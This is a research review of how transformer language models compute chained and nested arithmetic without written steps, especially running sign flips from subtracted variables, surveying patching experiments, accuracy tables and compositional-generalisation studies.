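Qwen2.5-7B did worst on problems such as 9 − (5 − 2), where one minus reverses the effect of another. If a network stored plus and minus as reusable variables, one might expect it to handle any arrangement of them, including those absent from its training data. Experiments on this are hard to interpret, because a model can fail on a pattern that appeared thousands of times in training and succeed on a problem that is new only in its length.

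Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of equations like this one:

a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 − b; c = ?

Every equation after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so every number fits into one token. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the values of a or b. It was trained on chains of one to five equations, with 25,000 different calculations for each length from two to five.

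### Equations in a fixed order

When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved 100% of new problems with up to five equations. It solved 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never seen chains that long. The recurrent networks of Hupkes and colleagues had also handled expression lengths left out of their training.

Patching showed that the model works out one equation at a time. Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two equations, sometimes altering the second result and sometimes keeping it. For example, "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" both give d = 15. When the second result changed, patching hidden states from the third equation onwards still affected the answer. When it stayed the same, the effect faded from the third equation onwards. The model must therefore pass on the result and not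 the numbers used to compute it. Restricting attention supported this. Each equation takes six tokens, and the model failed completely when a token could attend only to the latest six. Accuracy recovered quickly once it could also attend to the end of the previous equation.

Changing the first operator instead of a number produced effects along the same path, strongest at the end of each equation and moving to later layers with each step. These effects might come from the model passing on the operator itself, or only the result that the operator changed. Swapping operators while keeping the result fixed could distinguish the two. Modulo 23, 6 + 2 and 6 − 21 both equal 8, so swapping them changes the operator but not the value of a. If the model no longer uses the operator after the first equation, patching later states between these two problems should have no effect. The test with numbers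 suggests that outcome, but Lin and colleagues did not keep the result fixed when they changed operators.

A model that works this way never needs to track a running sign. Once it has computed a = 8, the equation b = 3 − a is an ordinary subtraction of two numbers, and the model no longer needs the steps that produced the 8.

### Shuffled equations

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on equations in varying order, with up to five orders for each calculation. This model did much worse, even on problems in the original order. Its accuracy depended mainly on how many equations subtracted a variable, as b = 3 − a does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for problems in the original order.

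| Equations | No subtracted variables | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | | |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With five equations and two or more subtracted variables, the model did no better than random guessing, which is right once in 23 times, or about 4%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the differences between 3, 4 and 5% are not meaningful. Length alone did little to lower accuracy, since the model still solved 92% of five-equation problems with no subtracted variables.

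A quarter of the equations after the first contained a subtracted variable, in both training and testing. The results therefore show that the model failed to learn a pattern it had seen in training, whereas the earlier experiment tested it on something new, chains of six and seven equations.

### Why subtracting a variable is hard

Without intermediate results, a model has to track the running sign of every number in the chain. The signs in the problem above change as follows.

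| Equation | Sign of 6 | Sign of 2 | Sign of 3 | Sign of 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 6 + 2 | + | + | | | 8 |
| b = 3 − a | − | − | + | | −5 |
| c = 4 − b | + | + | − | + | 9 |

Subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into it. The answer is 4 − 3 + 6 + 2 = 9. (Modulo 23, b is 18 instead of −5, but c is still 9.) In general,

running sign of a number = its sign in its own equation × (−1)^k

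where k is the number of later equations that subtract the variable. If there are none, each number simply keeps the sign it has in its own equation.

Lin and colleagues propose that the model takes a shortcut by chaining the numbers together directly. This works for a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, where 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct 9. In the problem with two subtracted variables, the 3 and the 4 come first in their equations and have no minus sign before them, so chaining gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. If the model attached each minus to the number in the same equation, it would get 6 + 2 − 3 − 4 = 1. The wrong answers would show which mistake the model makes, but Lin and colleagues report only accuracies.

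The model trained on shuffled equations can flip signs in short chains, so pure chaining is too simple an explanation of its behaviour. If an equation subtracts a variable, adding it instead gives the right answer only when its value is zero, about one time in 23. But the model solved 83% of three-equation problems with one subtracted variable, and 100% of two-equation problems, a quarter of which have a subtracted variable. It still seems to lack a rule that works for any number of flips.

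Hupkes and colleagues' GRU had similar trouble with right-branching expressions. The example, written out in full as 4 − (3 − (6 + 2)), is one of these.

Lin and colleagues studied subtracted variables inside GPT-2 Medium, a larger model pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on the shuffled equations. They changed the first number in three-equation problems and traced the effect by patching. For "number + variable", "variable + number" and "variable − number", patching affected the answer only at number tokens and at the end of the prompt. For "number − variable", it also affected the answer at the variable's token. They conclude that the model chains the numbers directly unless it has to subtract a variable, in which case it needs the variable's value.

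The last part of that conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because patching would alter the answer whether the variable's token held its full value or just the changed number with a reversed sign. Swapping the minus at that point for a plus could show whether the model reverses the sign there, but this analysis changed only numbers.

### What more training achieved

Lin and colleagues' figures are more encouraging than their statement that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers on five-equation problems in the original order, after training on shuffled equations.

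| Model | No subtracted variables | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
| The same, 50,000 calculations per length | 100 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 25 |
| The same, 500,000 five-equation calculations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100 | 98 | 79 | 62 | 40 |

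Starting from a pretrained model solved most of the problem for chains with up to three subtracted variables. Chains with four remained hard, but they are rare. If each of the last four equations has a one-in-four chance of subtracting its variable, all four do so in one chain in 256. That makes about 100 of the original 25,000 five-equation calculations and about 2,000 of the 500,000. Between those two dataset sizes, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy rose from 5% to 47%, which is far above guessing.

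The sudden drop from 97% to 5% in the second row suggests that GPT-2 Medium learned particular patterns of signs and saw too few examples of the rarest one. A network that applied one sign-flipping rule repeatedly should lose only a little accuracy with a fourth flip. When the equations were in reverse order, accuracy dropped one step earlier, from 84% with two subtracted variables to 6% with three.

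The order of the equations also determines where a running sign could be stored. In the original order, the model reads the 6 before any minus that could flip its sign, so the hidden state at the 6 can't contain the final running sign. In reverse order (c = 4 − b, b = 3 − a, a = 6 + 2), the minuses come first, and the model could compute the sign of the 6 as soon as it reads it. A model that tracks running signs should do better in reverse order. Qwen2.5-1.5B did, solving 69% of the problems with four subtracted variables, compared with 40% in the original order. GPT-2 Medium did worse in reverse order, so if Qwen2.5-1.5B does track running signs, not all the models do.

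### Larger models answering without written steps

Lin and colleagues also gave three-equation problems to four large models from 2024 and told them to answer directly. All intermediate results lay between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need to use arithmetic modulo 23 or handle negative numbers along the way. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-equation chains with no subtracted variables than on three-equation chains with two, so the number of steps was not its main difficulty.

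The models made similar errors when Lin and colleagues turned the equations into sentences about numbers of apples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to 35% with the sentences in order, and from 91% to 5% in reverse order. The large models' errors follow a pattern like that of the small GPT-2, but the researchers didn't examine the large models' hidden states, so these models might use the same shortcut, or they might compute intermediate results and handle them badly.

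These results are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. For the closest later evidence, Greenblatt (2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*) gave models nested expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), also without written steps. Each had five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. GPT-4o solved 15.0%, GPT-5.2 25.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.2%.

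Direct calculation had therefore improved a great deal by late 2025. Because the expressions mix subtraction with multiplication and division, these scores don't show whether subtracting an intermediate result is still especially hard. Sorting the errors by the number of sign flips would show this.

Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem ten times in the prompt raised the scores of Opus 4.5 to 59.8% and Gemini 3 Pro to 68.3%, but did not improve GPT-4o's. Repetition could help with running signs, because the model has already read the whole problem once, so the hidden state at a number in a later copy can include information about the operators that follow it. But Opus 4.5 improved almost as much, to 58.7%, when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 100, so it may simply benefit from having more tokens in which to calculate.

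### Longer numbers

A model may also have to apply familiar operators to unfamiliar numbers, such as longer ones. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a code for its position within its number, which helps a transformer line up units with units and tens with tens. They also wrote the numbers backwards, starting with the units. After training on additions of numbers with up to 20 digits, their best models solved up to 99% of additions of 100-digit numbers.

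In another experiment, they trained models on an even mix of additions and subtractions, again with up to 20 digits. These models ran a block of eight layers twice and learned to extrapolate to longer numbers for both operations. To do this, the models must apply the operator to digits in positions where they never saw it applied during training, which a lookup table tied to particular digit positions could not do.

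Writing the units first makes carries easier than they were for the small models of Quirke and colleagues, but it doesn't help in the same way when an answer is negative. Both 325 − 129 = 196 and 325 − 329 = −4 subtract a number ending in 9 from one ending in 5, but the answers end in 6 and 4. The model has to determine which number is larger before it can write the units digit. McLeish and colleagues don't report separate results for negative answers, so it is unclear whether their models extrapolate this comparison too.

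Success on longer numbers also doesn't distinguish between the four hypotheses. A network could succeed by sending one separately stored operator to every column of digits, or by using one set of components to add in every column and another to subtract.

### Adding one to every answer

Pretrained models can also pick up an extra operation from examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. A model that follows the pattern adds one to the true sum and answers 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B did so 86% of the time.

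Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six attention heads, which attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the earlier examples. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary additions, Gemma went back to ordinary addition every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

The heads contribute different parts of the extra step. For a number x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another raises the scores of all digits above x, and some weaker heads lower the score of x or x − 1. To test these contributions outside addition, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts in which the model would normally repeat a number, such as "2 = 2, 3 = ?". Together, the outputs of nine heads pushed the model towards x + 1. A fixed vector could not do this on its own, since it would favour the same digits whatever x was. Either the heads'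 outputs already depended on x, or later layers combined them with x.

Disabling the same six heads also sharply reduced accuracy in other tasks with an extra step, such as adding two to every sum or replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. The model can therefore apply an added step to new material, which is much of what a separately stored operation should make possible.

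This step, however, combines the operator and the number into a single "add one", so it is closer to the signed operand than to a separate plus. Ye and colleagues also tested steps of −2 and −1, and found that the heads' outputs changed accordingly. One head mainly writes steps of two, in either direction. This hints that the heads specialise partly by step size, and that plus and minus share components. The model also infers the step from examples rather than from an operator in the prompt, so it may handle an ordinary minus differently.

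The heads worked much less well when the extra step applied only to some problems. Ye and colleagues tested this with addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, but 60 + 16 is 76 as usual. Gemma correctly gave the ordinary answer in 93 of 100 problems that needed no change. It made the right change in only 14 of 100 problems where just the units digit had to change, and in 16 of 100 where both digits did. A running sign poses a similar problem, because whether to add or subtract a number depends on the rest of the expression.

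### Leaving out a combination of operators

One can test directly whether a network can recombine operators by leaving a combination out of training. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found that small transformers can handle unseen combinations of variables and numbers. The same MLP performs the modular addition whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables. However, their task did not include subtraction.

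In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number, each of which was +5, +1, −2 or −8. The training data included 14 of the 16 possible pairs, all except −2 followed by −8 and the reverse. No other pair changes a number by −10, so the networks could not reuse the answer to a pair from training.

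Whether the networks could apply the two missing pairs of operations depended on the size of the random weights at the start of training. Networks with large initial weights mostly memorised their training problems. Those with smaller weights solved new problems, but only for pairs they had seen in training. Those with very small weights learned each operation separately and could apply the two missing pairs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that the networks that could recombine operations had simpler weights, with many neurons pointing in a few shared directions.

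This comes closest to a test that leaves out a pattern of plus and minus and also examines how the network encodes what it has learned. But each operation was a single token combining the operator and the number, so the network never had to represent a minus separately from its number. The problems also involved no sign flips. In x − 2 − 8, for example, both numbers are subtracted.

A sign flip is harder because similar examples point to the wrong answer. Suppose one trains a network on three of these four kinds of expression, along with ordinary sums and differences of two numbers:

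| Expression | What happens to c | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| a + (b + c) | added | yes |
| a + (b − c) | subtracted | yes |
| a − (b + c) | subtracted | yes |
| a − (b − c) | added | no |

The two training expressions that differ from the missing one by a single operator both subtract c. A network that learned "subtract c if there is a minus anywhere" would fit all its training data but would compute 9 − (5 − 2) as 9 − 5 − 2 = 2 instead of 6.

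Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, studied a problem with the same structure. Small transformers had to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time, where each new value depends on whether a cell and its two neighbours contain an even or odd number of ones. Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight possible patterns of three cells. Methods that rely on similar examples always get the missing output wrong. The transformers got it right in 8 of 80 short training runs. For patterns on which they had failed at first, longer training succeeded in 47 of 60 runs.

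These models had indirect evidence about the missing output. They predicted four time steps in a row, so an error on the missing pattern led to further errors that training could correct. In a related experiment, models that predicted only one step never succeeded. A network trained on the three kinds of expression in the table would have such evidence only if a − (b − c) also occurred inside longer training expressions.

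Gray also trained transformers on chains of two operators, leaving out one of 49 possible pairs. The operators were logical operations and bit shifts, not plus and minus, and the model had to infer them from the numbers. It did better on the missing pairs than methods based on similarity. When Gray changed the numbers to fit a different operator in one position, the model identified the new operator in 77% to 100% of cases and usually kept the other one unchanged. This shows that the model identifies the two operators separately in its answers, but Gray changed only the input, so it doesn't show that the hidden states store them separately.

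### Separate storage and success

No published experiment seems to both leave an arrangement of plus and minus out of training and measure how the network encodes the operators. The four expressions above would be enough for one. If the network stores the outer operator separately at the last prompt token, copying that operator from 9 − (5 + 2) into 9 + (5 − 2) should make the network give the answer it normally gives to 9 − (5 − 2). The test would work even if that answer is wrong, so it could detect separate storage in a network that fails on the new arrangement.

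Separate storage would not guarantee the right answer, because the network also has to combine the operators correctly. If training has not taught it that two minuses cancel, a network could store the two operators separately and still apply the rule "subtract c if there is a minus anywhere". That rule gives the wrong answer for a − (b − c), where c should be added.

Success would not prove separate storage either. Given 9 − (5 − 2), the network could work out 5 − 2 = 3 first and then 9 − 3 = 6, like the GPT-2 trained on equations in a fixed order. By the last prompt token, the network might no longer represent the inner operator, only the resulting 3. It could also turn that 3 into −3 and add it to the 9, as the signed-operand hypothesis predicts.

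For comparison, one could train other networks on expressions without brackets, leaving out a − b − c. In these expressions, each number keeps the sign in front of it, and no minus reverses another. If these networks also failed on the form left out of training, the difficulty would be with unfamiliar pairs of operators in general. Failure only on a − (b − c) would point to difficulty tracking the running sign. Each version would need many training runs, since Li, Guo and Andreas found that the method a transformer learns can depend on chance.
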